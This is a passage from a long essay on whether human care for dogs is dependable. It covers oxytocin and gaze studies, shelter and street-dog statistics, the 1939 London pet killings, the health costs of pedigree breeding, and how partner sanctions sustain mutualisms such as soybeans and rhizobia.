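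Kekecs and colleagues also objected to how the team had compared the two species. A significant correlation in dogs and a non-significant one in wolves does not show that the species differ, because the sample of 11 wolves may be too small to detect a correlation. They drew repeated samples of 11 from the dog data, where the correlation between gaze and the owner's oxytocin was 0.53, and 71 percent of those samples also failed to reach significance. A reliable comparison would have needed about 44 wolves and 44 dogs. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

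Fiset and Plourde (2015), in *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*, asked why the effect appeared only in dogs that gazed for a long time, since a loop that evolved in all dogs should not be limited to some. All the dogs were adults, so they could have learned that looking at people brings rewards. At least one member of the research group took part with his own two dogs, although participants were not supposed to know the experiment's purpose.

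#### Later experiments

Later results are mixed, and several studies found no effect in people. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, tested 20 women and their dogs. On separate days, each woman spent 15 minutes cuddling her own dog, another dog she knew, or a furry toy dog. On another day she stroked her own dog with an artificial hand while wearing sunglasses and facing away.

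None of these sessions reliably changed the women's oxytocin levels or the dogs'. Individual results varied widely. Oxytocin rose by more than 10 percent in 13 women after they cuddled their own dog, and in 12 after they cuddled the toy.

The method may have hidden a small effect. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues used a different laboratory test from the earlier studies, and some stored samples gave different values when the laboratory measured them again months later. But they note that a study using the older kind of test also found no increase in dogs.

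In *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release*, Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison between dogs and wolves. People at a research centre in Austria had hand-raised the 10 wolves and 11 dogs in much the same way. Twelve women who worked there took turns petting the animals through a fence for five minutes and then gave them a short training session. The women's oxytocin did not measurably change with either species.

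Wirobski and colleagues then tested ten pet dogs and found that dogs that spent more time in contact with their owners had higher oxytocin. The team attributed this to the dogs' lives as pets, because the dogs at the centre had shown no such pattern.

Studies of other groups and with other measures have not settled the matter. *Effects of human-animal interaction on salivary and urinary oxytocin* (2024) reports that children's urinary oxytocin stayed close to its starting level when they were with dogs. *Dogs showed lower parasympathetic activity during mutual gazing while owners did not* describes a study that used heart rate instead of hormones and found no change in 22 owners when their dogs looked at them. *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief*, a review from October 2026, still calls the oxytocin loop the "signature finding" of the field.

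Even a successful replication would not show that dogs gave people a new value. MacLean and Hare argue that dogs activate a system that evolved to bond mothers with their children. Comparing dogs with wolves tests whether dogs changed during domestication, not whether people did.

### Raised eyebrows and adoption

People who like a dog's face in a laboratory might not adopt the dog, so Waller and colleagues studied adoptions from four shelters in England. They filmed 29 dogs of similar types, mostly bull terriers and mastiffs, while an experimenter stood in front of each kennel for two minutes with one hand out. They counted how often each dog raised its inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look larger, and then recorded how many days it waited for a home.

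They excluded two dogs that had waited unusually long, 82 and 87 days. Among the other 27, dogs that raised their eyebrows more often tended to leave sooner (the correlation was −0.50). The team fitted this curve to the data:

days in the shelter = 114.12 × (number of eyebrow raises)^−0.515

According to the curve, a dog that raised its eyebrows five times would wait about 50 days, one that raised them ten times about 35 days, and one that raised them 15 times about 28 days.

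The result is fragile. The team tested 12 possible predictors, including ear movements, age and tail wagging, and the more predictors a study tests, the more likely one of them is to look important by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.004, and the *p*-value for eyebrow raising was 0.008. Waller and colleagues acknowledge that none of their correlations would remain significant after this correction. They also filmed the dogs with an experimenter rather than with the people who adopted them, so they could not see what those people had responded to.

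Even if adopters did respond to the eyebrows, they may have felt sorry for the dogs rather than thought of babies, because people raise their inner eyebrows when they are sad. Raised eyebrows also expose more of the white of the eye, which can make people feel watched. Under any of these explanations, dogs need not have given people a new value, since people already cared for babies and pitied one another.

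Other experiments examined why dogs make the expression. In *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs*, dogs moved their faces more when a person faced them than when she had her back turned, and the sight of food made no difference. But the study found no evidence that they chose particular expressions to suit the person's attention. *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* links the expression to eye movements rather than to communication. A dog could still benefit from the expression without knowing its effect.

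If people at a shelter prefer large eyes or a sad look, they will adopt dogs with those features first, whether or not the muscle behind the expression evolved during domestication.

### Hunting dogs on five continents

Most of this research comes from rich Western countries, while perhaps three-quarters of the world's dogs live in other circumstances. For *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested 164 hunting dogs with their owners in rural Germany, Vanuatu, Mongolia, Madagascar and the Peruvian Amazon. Each owner answered 31 questions, and the team tried to give every dog the same six behavioural tests.

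The team expected large cultural differences but found mostly similarities. Every owner enjoyed having the dog around at least some of the time, and all but one said the dog sometimes made life better. In every country, more than 90 percent of owners said they could at least sometimes rely on their dog and that it would at least sometimes try to protect them.

Peru was the main exception. Owners there rated the relationship lower than owners in any other country did and were more likely to regret having a dog. Bräuer and colleagues point out that Peruvian hunters sometimes hunt without dogs, which suggests that people care less about dogs they don't need. But German hunters also sometimes go without dogs, and their ratings were not unusually low.

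Owners did differ in how well they could read their dogs. In one test, an experimenter hid food in one of four cups while the dog watched and the owner was away. The owner then came back and had to choose a cup based on the dog's behaviour. Owners in Vanuatu chose correctly 82 percent of the time and those in Peru 43 percent, with the other three countries in between, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Hunters in Vanuatu have to follow their dogs' signals through dense forest to find wild pigs, so they have good reason to learn them. Dogs have evidently influenced what these people can do, but an owner can read a dog well without wanting it to thrive.

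The similarities fit a widespread human readiness to bond with dogs, but they don't prove that this readiness is inborn. All five societies kept dogs for hunting, and people who depend on an animal may come to value it for that reason alone. Owners may also have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted, and translation could have changed some questions.

An earlier study also suggests that a dog's work matters. *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample* (Chira et al., 2023) compared 124 societies using ethnographers' written accounts. According to Bräuer and colleagues, societies that kept dogs for hunting were more likely to treat them as persons, for example by naming them or mourning their deaths.

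Culture probably matters too. National Geographic describes the psychologist Harold Herzog's theory that people are born ready to form attachments and that culture, which can change quickly, strongly influences them. People may therefore learn to treat dogs as family largely from other people.

### Archer's comparison with the cuckoo

Caring for another species is an evolutionary puzzle, because food and attention given to a pet could go to a child. *Pets in the Family* calls pet keeping even more puzzling than adoption, since an adopted child may later contribute to the household.

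In *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), Archer argues that pets manipulate responses that evolved for human relationships, mainly those between parents and children. He doesn't mean that a dog plans this. In *Reigning cats and dogs*, he calls pets "the cuckoos in our nests" and classifies them as social parasites, animals that benefit from a relationship at the other party's expense.

However, Archer prefers to compare pets to a small beetle that lives in ants' nests. Ants recognise one another by touch and smell, and the beetle copies those signals well enough for the ants to take it in and care for it. He thinks pets have similarly, though less completely, come to produce the signals that prompt people to act as parents.

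In Archer's account, a baby-like face only starts the relationship. People grow attached to pets because they can play with them, talk to them and imagine that their pets understand them. Pets also offer affection without the judgement that people expect from one another. Archer mentions a survey in which some American vets reported clients who said they would rather lose their spouse than their pet.

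Many owners do get something back. Dogs can help hunters find meat and help shepherds manage larger flocks, which makes the relationship a mutualism. But these benefits depend on the work a dog does, and a household pet may do none. Even in hunting, Smith notes that dogs improve results in some places and not in others, depending on the prey and the habitat.

Archer requires evidence that owners have more surviving children than people without pets before he accepts that pets benefit them in evolutionary terms. This is a demanding standard, and his own claim that pets harm owners in those terms has not met a comparable one. He infers the harm from the money, time and affection that owners spend on pets, and says that it probably matters most when resources are scarce. But some of that money would otherwise have gone on things like holidays rather than on children. A bird that raises a cuckoo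 often loses its whole brood, a far greater loss than most dog owners bear.

#### What the health evidence supports

If pets made people healthier, owners might gain even from a dog that did no work. Archer found only minor benefits to health and well-being in the research available in 1997. In an interview in Sun Journal's *Why do we love pets?* (2018), John Bradshaw, who helped found the academic study of relations between people and animals, says there is evidence that interacting with a pet reduces stress, provided the pet behaves. The article also reports his view that living longer is certainly not the reason people love pets.

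*Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* is more positive and cites studies in which touching a dog lowered blood pressure and cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. But a brief calming effect doesn't show that owning a dog improves health over many years. Comparing owners with non-owners doesn't easily settle this, because people who are already healthy and can afford a dog are more likely to get one.

"Parasite" is probably too strong a word for most pet dogs, since even a modest benefit to their owners' health would count against it. Owners may also enjoy their dogs in ways unrelated to their health or the number of children they raise. But Archer's explanation of how the attachment starts could be right even if he is wrong about the harm to owners.

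### A cuckoo, a sheepdog and a robot

A cuckoo chick gets food from birds of another species by begging in their nest. It doesn't need to know anything about those birds, because they already have a strong tendency to put food into begging mouths. The same chick would get no food by begging in the nest mound of an Australian brush turkey, which gives its chicks no care after they hatch. A weaker party can therefore trigger a disposition without any understanding, but only if the stronger party already has that disposition.

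A working sheepdog can get care without prompting parental feeling. The shepherd wants the sheep moved and the dog can move them, so even a shepherd with no affection for dogs has a reason to feed this one. The dog is again relying on something the shepherd already wanted, but here it must be able to do the work, and care given only for that reason depends on the dog staying useful. Many shepherds are also fond of their dogs, which gives them a second reason to look after them.

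A robot pet has no biological need for care and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings that care could improve. But a manufacturer can give it large eyes and make it whimper when its owner leaves the room. An owner who grows fond of it is responding to those features, much as people can become attached to a chatbot. People can therefore grow fond of something that cannot benefit from their care, and other things with the right features could compete with dogs for human affection. The toy dog in the experiment by Marshall-Pescini and colleagues is a rough test of this. But the women's oxytocin did not reliably rise with real dogs either, so the result cannot show whether a toy works as well as a real dog.

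Affection for a particular dog is harder to explain by features alone. Someone who has lived with a dog for ten years won't usually exchange it for a puppy with bigger eyes. Archer says that attached owners will go on caring for a pet even when it is a drain on them. Such an owner wants this dog to live and be well, an aim the owner did not have before they met. In the sense of alignment used here, the owner is aligned with the dog, even though the feeling began with a response meant for babies.

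So dogs change what individual people want by becoming something those people care about. People already formed such attachments to their children and to one another, and the evidence does not show that dogs gave them the capacity to do so.

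## When people stop caring for dogs

An owner can sincerely want a dog to live and be well for its own sake, yet stop caring for it after losing a home or becoming afraid. To judge whether human care for dogs is dependable, we have to look at dogs that had little to offer or had become a burden. The oldest possible example is a sick puppy that died more than 14,000 years ago.

### The puppy from Bonn-Oberkassel

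In 1914, quarry workers at Oberkassel, now a suburb of Bonn, Germany, found the skeletons of a man of about 40 and a woman of about 25, along with part of a dog's. Somebody had sprinkled the bodies with red hematite powder and covered them with blocks of basalt. In *A new look at an old dog*, Janssens, Giemsch and colleagues (2018) concluded that the dog had been gravely ill and that people had probably nursed it.

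The dog died at about 27 or 28 weeks old. It had its adult teeth, but some of its bones were still growing. Several teeth have a horizontal band of damaged enamel. Enamel forms gradually as a tooth develops, and a serious illness can interrupt this, so the position of a band shows roughly when the animal was sick. Janssens and colleagues dated the clearest band, which crosses four teeth, to about 19 weeks of age, and two fainter ones on the canine tooth to weeks 21 and 23. The dog also had severe gum disease, which is very unusual in a puppy and may mean its immune system was weak.

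The team favours a diagnosis of canine distemper, a viral disease that lasts about three weeks. It starts with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. Pneumonia can follow in the second week, when 80 to 90 percent of infected dogs die. This puppy lived for about eight weeks after the first band formed. Janssens, a veterinary surgeon before he became an archaeologist, told Universiteit Leiden (2018) that somebody must have kept it warm and clean and given it food and water. The puppy was too sick to work, so the team inferred that people had cared for it out of compassion and expected nothing back.

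Smith and Marsh et al. both repeat the inference that people cared for the dog, but they rely on the 2018 paper and did not re-examine the teeth. The distemper diagnosis is also uncertain. Distemper leaves no virus in old bone that a laboratory could test for, and Janssens et al. say that other infections, malnutrition and stress cause similar bands in other species. *Clinicial-pathologic correlations of non-trauma related Odontodysplasia in 28 dogs*, a study of modern dogs with malformed teeth, found that two-thirds of those with the generalised form had a history of distemper. Distemper is therefore a good guess, but the other third had no such history.

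The timing may also be wrong. According to *An update on oral manifestations of systemic disorders in dogs and cats*, the hard tissue of a dog's adult teeth forms between birth and eight weeks of age. If so, the illness struck much earlier than week 19, when the puppy's mother might still have been feeding it. Two of its premolars never formed at all, which would also fit an early illness if the virus destroyed the tooth buds, as Janssens and colleagues think possible. (Earlier researchers supposed that people had knocked those teeth out with a rock to make the dog's bite less dangerous, according to Mare, the Leiden university newspaper. Janssens scanned the jaw and found no fractures.)

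The dog's odds of surviving without care depend on whether the three bands record three illnesses or one. If there were three, and each would have killed 80 to 90 percent of untended dogs, the chance of surviving them all is 0.1 to 0.8 percent (0.1³ to 0.2³). But three bands within five weeks could also come from one long illness, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of survival is not remarkable. Janssens and colleagues also cite a sample of 544 unvaccinated dogs and wolves in which no adult had such bands, and infer that every infected puppy had died. The sample would look the same if few of the animals had caught distemper as puppies. Hawks warns more generally about inferring care from skeletons, since many wild primates survive the loss of a limb without surgery or direct care.

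It is still more likely than not that somebody helped this puppy, since it lived among people who later placed it in a grave with their dead. Their motive is harder to establish. They may have hoped it would become a good hunting dog, just as a farmer may sit up all night with a sick calf partly because the calf is valuable. Janssens and colleagues suggest that dogs were becoming more valuable for hunting at the time, as woodland replaced open steppe. They also cannot say whether the dog died of its illnesses or somebody, possibly one of the people who had cared for it, killed it to accompany its two dead owners.

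### How many dogs have nobody

The world has somewhere between 700 million and a little over 1 billion dogs, and most do not live as pets do in rich countries. *Disconnected Lives*, a January 2026 review, puts the share of free-ranging, community or loosely owned dogs at 75 to 80 percent. Humane World for Animals' *Free-roaming dog population surveys* (2025) gives 70 to 75 percent.

Counts of free-roaming dogs include dogs with owners, who may let them out in the morning and feed them at night. *Sociodemographic and Dog‐Management Factors Associated With Free‐Roaming Dogs* (Mshelbwala, Weese and colleagues, 2026) found that 58.5 percent of surveyed dogs in Nigeria and 78.7 percent in Sierra Leone roamed freely. In the Brazilian city of Foz do Iguaçu, *Spatial distribution and population dynamics of free-roaming (stray and semi-domiciled) dogs* found an owner, household or regular caretaker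 for about 60 percent of 1,125 free-roaming dogs.

Estimates of the number of ownerless dogs worldwide vary widely. *Reproductive Control in Dogs with Emphasis on Anti-GnRH Immunocastration* says fewer than 10 percent of dogs are truly ownerless, which would be at most 90 million by its estimate of the total. But a study sponsored by the pet-food company Mars counted 143 million dogs on the streets and another 12 million in shelters in only 20 countries, according to Petfood Industry. Estimates for a single country can differ just as much. For India's street dogs, Mehta (2025), in *From Pets To Strays*, gives 15.3 million, while *Owned-Dog Demographics, Ownership Dynamics, and Attitudes across Three States of India* gives 62 million. The number of dogs that no particular person is responsible for is therefore very uncertain, but it is at least in the tens of millions and may well exceed 100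 million.

#### Shelters

The best records of what happens to unwanted dogs come from the United States. The ASPCA, an animal-welfare charity, estimates in *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* that 2.8 million dogs entered American shelters and rescues in 2025. About 2 million found new homes, 542,000 went back to their owners, and shelters killed 320,000. Among dogs and cats combined, 59 percent arrived as strays and 30 percent were given up by their owners.

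American shelters killed about 597,000 dogs and cats in 2025, down from, by most estimates, more than 10 million a year in the early 1970s. The ASPCA's 2025 figure excludes animals that died in shelters of other causes. ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026) puts the total including those deaths at 757,000. The review of reproductive control in dogs still cites an older figure of 2.7 million healthy, adoptable animals killed in shelters each year.

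#### Street dogs in Türkiye and India

For twenty years, Turkish law required towns to catch stray dogs, neuter and vaccinate them, and return them to where they found them. In July 2024, after a campaign about attacks on children, parliament replaced this with a law that requires towns to keep captured dogs in shelters until someone adopts them. Vets may kill dogs that are dangerous or incurably ill. The government estimated there were about 4 million strays, but shelters had room for about 105,000. Opponents called the new law a massacre law because they did not believe towns would build enough shelters. The Constitutional Court refused to strike it down in May 2025, and towns have until the end of 2028 to build the shelters.

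On 11 August 2025, two judges of India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to move all street dogs in and around Delhi into shelters and never release them. After protests by people who feed and defend the dogs, three judges of the court changed the order on 22 August. They told the authorities to sterilise and vaccinate the dogs and return them to their own streets, unless they were rabid or aggressive. In November the court tightened the rules again for schools, hospitals, and bus and railway stations, ordering that dogs captured there not be returned.

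The judges had to consider a real danger. India has an estimated 20 million dog bites and 18,000 to 20,000 human deaths from rabies a year, according to *Changes in free-roaming dog population demographics and health*, and dogs cause 99 percent of human rabies cases. Many people who want street dogs to live would still not want one near a school.

#### Dogs as food

People also farm, steal and kill dogs for meat. Animal campaigners have long estimated that around 30 million dogs a year are killed for meat across Asia, though no government keeps the records needed to check this. In January 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted 208 to 0 to ban breeding, killing and selling dogs for food. The ban takes effect on 7 February 2027 and does not make it a crime to eat dog meat.

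When the law passed, South Korean farms held roughly 470,000 of these dogs. Millions of other dogs in the country, members of the same species, were household pets. The two groups were treated differently because people kept them for different purposes. The ban is good evidence that a custom can change in dogs' favour within a generation or two. It also left the farmed dogs with no buyers and very few people willing to adopt them, so the government offered farmers money to close early.

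### September 1939

All these dogs lived in peacetime. Wartime Britain is a test of how a sudden shock affects pets whose owners had chosen them and were, by most accounts, fond of them.

Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939. Within about a week, owners in London had some 400,000 cats and dogs killed, according to the historian Hilda Kean in *The Great Cat and Dog Massacre* (2017). That was about 26 percent of the city's cats and dogs. A figure of 750,000 for the whole country is also cited, but the evidence for it is weaker. Owners queued outside vets' surgeries and animal charities, and some charities ran short of chloroform.

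No bombs had fallen on London, and heavy bombing was still a year away. Food rationing started only in January 1940. The government had not ordered anyone to kill a pet, but an official committee on animals in air raids had advised owners to send their animals to the countryside if they could. If they could not, and no neighbour would take the animals, the committee said it was kindest to have them destroyed. Public air-raid shelters did not admit animals. Many families were sending their children away or expected to leave home themselves, and people remembered the food shortages of the previous war. They also expected gas attacks and had no way to protect a dog from them.

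Kean notes that vets and several charities urged owners to wait, and within weeks some owners regretted killing their pets. Many probably believed they were sparing the animal something worse. If so, they killed their pets partly because they cared about them. But healthy dogs still died because their owners had misjudged a danger and the dogs had nobody to appeal to.

The other 74 percent of London's cats and dogs, which works out to more than a million animals, survived that week. Their owners had faced the same fears and the same advice, and many later shared scarce food with their pets through years of rationing. The episode shows how quickly care can end under stress, but also that most owners kept caring for their pets.

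### What care depends on

*Ownership* probably matters most. A stray in an American shelter may be as friendly as a pet, but only the pet has a person who would notice if it were gone. Under the Turkish law, a captured dog can leave the shelter for good only if someone adopts it. A dog loses the protection of ownership if its owner abandons it. NDTV traces a surge in Romania's strays to the 1980s, when many people moved from villages to cities and left their dogs behind.

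The broadest evidence for *usefulness* is in *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample*, which compares 124 societies. The more jobs dogs had in a society, the more likely people were to care for them and the less likely to mistreat them. This held after controlling for climate, farming, and societies' shared ancestry and location. Societies with herding dogs were more likely to care for them, and societies with watchdogs were less likely to mistreat them. Societies that hunted with dogs were more likely to treat them as persons, but not clearly more likely to care for them. Warao hunters in Venezuela kept their dogs hungry because they thought hungry dogs hunted better.

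Usefulness can therefore give people a reason to withhold care as well as to provide it. Good care and ill-treatment can also occur in the same society, as they did in 32 of the 77 societies with full records. The coding exaggerates this overlap somewhat, because a single good practice, such as feeding dogs human food, counted as care, and a single bad one, such as not treating illness, counted as ill-treatment. But some individual accounts are hard to attribute to the coding. An ethnographer wrote that the Mbuti of central Africa valued their hunting dogs and yet kicked them "mercilessly from the day they are born to the day they die". Among the Aweikoma of Brazil, a hunting dog stayed close to its owner all its life, and people might kill it when he died.

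Trouble, as well as expense, can lead people to give up a dog. In the Mars study, about 15 percent of owners were considering giving up a pet within the next year, and one person in four had done so in the past, according to Kinship's *A New Report Finds That 35% of Cats and Dogs Are Homeless*. More than a third of those who had given up a pet blamed its behaviour. Housing was another common reason, since many landlords do not accept pets. Owners who have to choose between a dog and a flat may be just as attached to their dogs as owners who never face that choice.

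*Perceived danger* can override the rest quickly, as it did in London and Delhi. Dogs and their defenders can't control how dangerous people think dogs are. One widely reported attack can change how people treat thousands of dogs that have never bitten anyone.

*Local custom* affects all of these. The Mars study classed 69 percent of pets in Greece as homeless but only 5 percent in the United Kingdom. That difference seems too large to be explained by how much individuals in the two countries like animals. Custom can even lead a community to treat some of its dogs better than others. The Mutair, a people of Arabia, fed their salukis well and let them sleep inside the tent, but they considered their watchdogs unclean, fed them little and kept them outside.

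None of these conditions is strictly necessary. An old, incontinent spaniel has no job and is expensive to keep, but its owner may carry it up the stairs every night. Street dogs in Delhi have no owners, but people feed them and have gone to court on their behalf. Even so, a dog with an owner, a job and no record of biting is much safer than a dog with none of these advantages, and dogs usually have little control over which ones they have.

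### Affection and harm in pedigree breeding

People can also love a dog deeply and still fail to serve its interests. The clearest example is breeding dogs for an extreme appearance.

Distinct types of dog are thousands of years old, but the modern breed dates from Victorian Britain, where the first recorded dog show took place in 1859. As *A new future for dog breeding* (Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues, 2025) explains, each breed has a written standard that describes the ideal dog, and judges award prizes to the dogs that match it best. Breeders then breed from the winners. Each breed also has a registry, and once it closes, only the offspring of registered dogs can join.

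Both rules cause harm over time. A closed registry is a closed gene pool, often one that started with few animals, and a champion male that fathers hundreds of puppies spreads any harmful gene he carries. More puppies then inherit two copies of it, one from each parent, and fall ill. Meanwhile the standards can reward damaging shapes directly. The American standard for the bulldog asks for a face that is "extremely short". Even where the wording is milder, judges tend to notice the dog that stands out, so ears get longer and muzzles shorter from one generation to the next. Proschowsky and colleagues compare this to a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated signal that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. (A flat face with big eyes also exaggerates the babyish features that prompt people to care for animals.)

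The flat faces of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs make it harder for them to breathe. Their skulls are shorter, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match, so it blocks the airway. In a 2022 study, Dan O'Neill and colleagues compared the veterinary records of 4,308 pugs with those of 21,835 other British dogs. Pugs had about 54 times the odds of having this breathing disorder and about 1.9 times the odds of having at least one recorded disorder of any kind. In a 2024 study of more than 580,000 British dogs, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues found a median lifespan of 9.8 years for French bulldogs and 12.5 years for dogs overall.

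Rowena Packer and colleagues surveyed 2,168 owners of the three breeds in 2019 and found that they were very strongly attached to their dogs. More than a third said their dog had trouble coping with heat, and about a fifth said it had needed surgery for a problem caused by its shape. But 71 percent rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible. Many seem to have regarded snoring and panting as normal for the breed.

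Buyers, breeders and judges can harm dogs without wishing them ill. The buyer loves a breed's face, the breeder supplies it and the judge applies the breed standard. Proschowsky and colleagues say that buying a crossbreed doesn't reliably solve the problem, because fashionable crosses have health and behavioural problems of their own. They recommend reopening the breed registries, rewriting the standards and selecting for health.

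### Three things people might care about

People use "loving dogs" to describe three different things. An owner who pays for a pug's airway surgery cares about that pug, a breeder who wants pugs to still exist in a hundred years cares about a kind of dog, and someone who leaves the door open because the dog is scratching at it is responding to what the dog wants. These can require opposite actions, as three ordinary practices show.

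| Practice | For the individual dog | For dogs as a kind | For what dogs want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutering | Prevents some diseases and raises the risk of others | Reduces numbers, with no threat to the species | Prevents mating and weakens the urge to mate |
| Pedigree breeding | Gives the dog its life, sometimes with built-in illness | Preserves a breed but can make it sicklier | Removes the choice of mate |
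| Euthanasia | Spares a dying dog pain, but costs a healthy one its future | Makes almost no difference at present | Ends suffering the dog tries to escape, without its agreement |

Neutering seems easiest to justify by its effect on dogs as a whole, because fewer unwanted puppies are born and so fewer dogs die in shelters. It may also help the individual dog, since some owners will not keep a male that roams or fights. But a dog that slips out to find a mate plainly wants to mate, and surgery resolves the conflict with its owner by removing much of that desire. The argument that the dog then has nothing to miss also implies that people could satisfy any animal by changing it until it wanted only what they were prepared to give.

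Breeding raises a different puzzle, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. A particular pug with breathing trouble could not have been born as a healthy dog of another shape, because different parents would have produced a different animal. If its life is worth living despite the illness, the breeder has not made that pug worse off. The objection to breeding such dogs is easier to state for dogs as a kind, because people could have chosen to bring healthier ones into the world. Breeders also seldom consider which mates the dogs themselves would choose. Free-ranging dogs have several partners but do not mate entirely at random, which suggests that they have preferences.

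It matters a great deal why someone euthanizes a dog. An owner who ends the life of a dog with untreatable cancer is acting for that dog. A shelter that kills a healthy dog to make room may be acting for the other dogs that will get the space. Both are called euthanasia, but only the first is a mercy to the dog that dies. A dog in pain clearly wants the pain to stop, but nobody knows whether it has any view about the years it would lose.

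Dogs' wishes usually carry the least weight. An owner who looks after a dog's health is aligned with the dog's good but can still ignore most of what it wants. *Disconnected Lives* argues that dogs need steady social partners to remain emotionally stable, and contrasts the social lives of free-ranging dogs with the closely managed lives of urban pets. A well-fed pet that sees the vet twice a year may still spend nine hours a day alone in a flat, while a street dog may choose its companions and mates but go hungry.

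### What the number of dogs proves

Defenders of the third premise have a serious reply. Whatever happens to individual dogs, the wolves whose descendants joined people left far more offspring than the wolves that stayed away. The world has 700 million to 1 billion dogs and only about 200,000 to 250,000 grey wolves, or between 2,800 and 5,000 dogs for every wolf.

Legal protection for dogs has also grown. Britain's first national law against cruelty to animals, in 1822, covered horses, cattle and sheep but not dogs, which gained protection in 1835. The maximum sentence for animal cruelty in England and Wales rose from six months to five years in 2021. Some reforms address the failures that led to pets being killed in 1939. When Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast in 2005, many people refused to leave because rescuers would not take their animals. The following year, Congress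 passed a law requiring disaster plans to provide for pets.

Those people risked drowning for their pets, and many owners make smaller sacrifices every day. Americans spent about $150 billion on pets of all kinds in 2024. Faunalytics' *What Dogs Can Teach Us About Global Challenges* estimates that China's dogs and cats use as many resources as 70 to 245 million people need. Even the low end of that range is a very large transfer from people to dogs and cats. People have kept up care on this scale for many years, so it is more than a whim.

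This is good evidence that many owned dogs can rely on people, particularly where law and custom support them. The population figures are weaker evidence, partly because people not only fed dogs but also shot, trapped and poisoned wolves, wiping them out across much of Europe and the United States. Killing wolves made the ratio of dogs to wolves much larger without making dogs any better off.

A large population is also compatible with short, bad lives. In a population that is neither growing nor shrinking, the number of animals alive is

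number alive = births per year × average lifespan in years

A town where 100 dogs are born each year and live for 12 years on average has 1,200 dogs. So does a town where 600 are born each year and live for two. A census would give the same figure for both towns, though six times as many dogs die each year in the second.

Many free-ranging dogs live in something like the second town. In a study published in 2016, Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 puppies born on the streets of West Bengal, India. Only 19 percent survived to seven months, about the age at which they could breed. People caused a large part of the deaths, directly or through traffic. A visitor would have seen mainly the survivors. The same problem affects the finding from Foz do Iguaçu that about 77 percent of the free-roaming dogs were at an ideal weight, because the survey could not include dogs that had already died.

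Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not those descendants enjoy their lives. The success of dogs is therefore strong evidence that living with people helped the lineage spread, which would matter a great deal to anyone who mainly feared extinction, but it is weak evidence about welfare. Whether a dog has a good life depends on its health, company, freedom to do what it wants, and lifespan, all of which vary enormously among the world's dogs.

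## How a weaker partner keeps its place

Many species depend on a partner that has far more power over them than they have over it. Biologists study why these relationships last, since each side could often do better by taking what the other offers and giving less in return. Their explanations help show why people have kept so many dogs but got rid of most of their working horses.

### From mutualism to parasitism and back

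Biologists distinguish mutualism, commensalism and parasitism by how a relationship affects the number of descendants each species leaves, but the boundaries between the three are not sharp. A wolf that eats a camp's discarded bones is a commensal as long as this makes little difference to the camp. If the wolf's presence also warns the camp of strangers, the relationship becomes a mutualism, and if the wolf starts to steal fresh meat, it may become a parasite. *To clean or not to clean* reports that bluestreak cleaner wrasse in one tidal lagoon both removed parasites from other fish and bit them.

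Evolution can also turn a mutualism into parasitism, or the reverse. Yucca moths pollinate yucca plants and lay eggs in the flowers, where the larvae eat some of the seeds. *From friend to foe and back* (2025) describes lineages of these moths that stopped pollinating but kept laying eggs. It also describes microbes that began as parasites, became less harmful and ended up as mutualists.

A moth that skips pollination saves effort and still feeds its young, so it is puzzling that any moths keep pollinating. Biologists call a partner a cheat if it takes the benefit without providing the service, whether or not it does so intentionally. They have four main explanations for why cheats don't take over.

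The simplest mechanism is by-product benefit, in which one party helps another by doing what it would do anyway. A dog that barks at intruders to defend its own sleeping place also protects the people asleep nearby. It would gain nothing by barking less, so it has no reason to cheat.

Two parties may also be tied so that neither can leave descendants unless the other does. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now reach the next generation only when the plant reproduces, so any that harm the plant reduce their own chances of being passed on. People and dogs are not tied this way, because a family can have children whatever happens to its dog.

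Partner choice and sanctions both favour better partners, but at different stages. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* places partner choice before the exchange of resources and sanctions during it. A shepherd uses partner choice when picking a puppy from good working parents, and a sanction when giving up on a grown dog because it chases the sheep.

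Only a party with something to withhold can impose a sanction, and that party is usually the stronger one. Sanctions therefore do more to explain why weaker partners provide good service than why stronger partners treat them well. A weaker partner's main defence is often its ability to leave.

### Soybeans that cut off their bacteria

Soybeans and other legumes get much of their nitrogen from rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in small swellings on the plants' roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, a process known as fixing, and the plant gives them carbon compounds in return. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, which the bacteria could otherwise use to multiply.

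The arrangement looks easy to exploit. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) explains that each plant picks up its bacteria from the soil rather than inheriting them from its parent, so the bacteria can do well even if the plant does badly. Several strains usually live on one plant, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen could live off a plant that the others keep healthy. Bacteria also evolve much faster than their hosts. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) notes that they can divide every few hours, while plants usually have one generation a year.

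In 2003, a team of biologists tested whether soybeans respond to cheating bacteria. They used normal bacteria and blocked them from fixing nitrogen, because a naturally unproductive strain might have differed from a productive one in other ways. They replaced the nitrogen in the air with argon, which the bacteria cannot use, and left the oxygen at its usual level. This cut nitrogen fixation to about 1 percent of normal.

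They did this first to whole plants, then to half of each plant's roots, and finally to single nodules, as the swellings are called. In the last two experiments, each plant had both productive and unproductive bacteria, so it could treat them differently.

The bacteria that could not fix nitrogen left about half as many descendants as the others. Within 48 hours, the unproductive nodules had less oxygen inside and let less in. Bacteria need oxygen to get energy from their food, so the plants had probably limited the bacteria's growth by restricting their oxygen. A shortage of nitrogen in the bacteria themselves is a less likely cause, because the team calculated that fixing nitrogen at even 1 percent of the normal rate would have let them quadruple during the ten-day single-nodule experiment.

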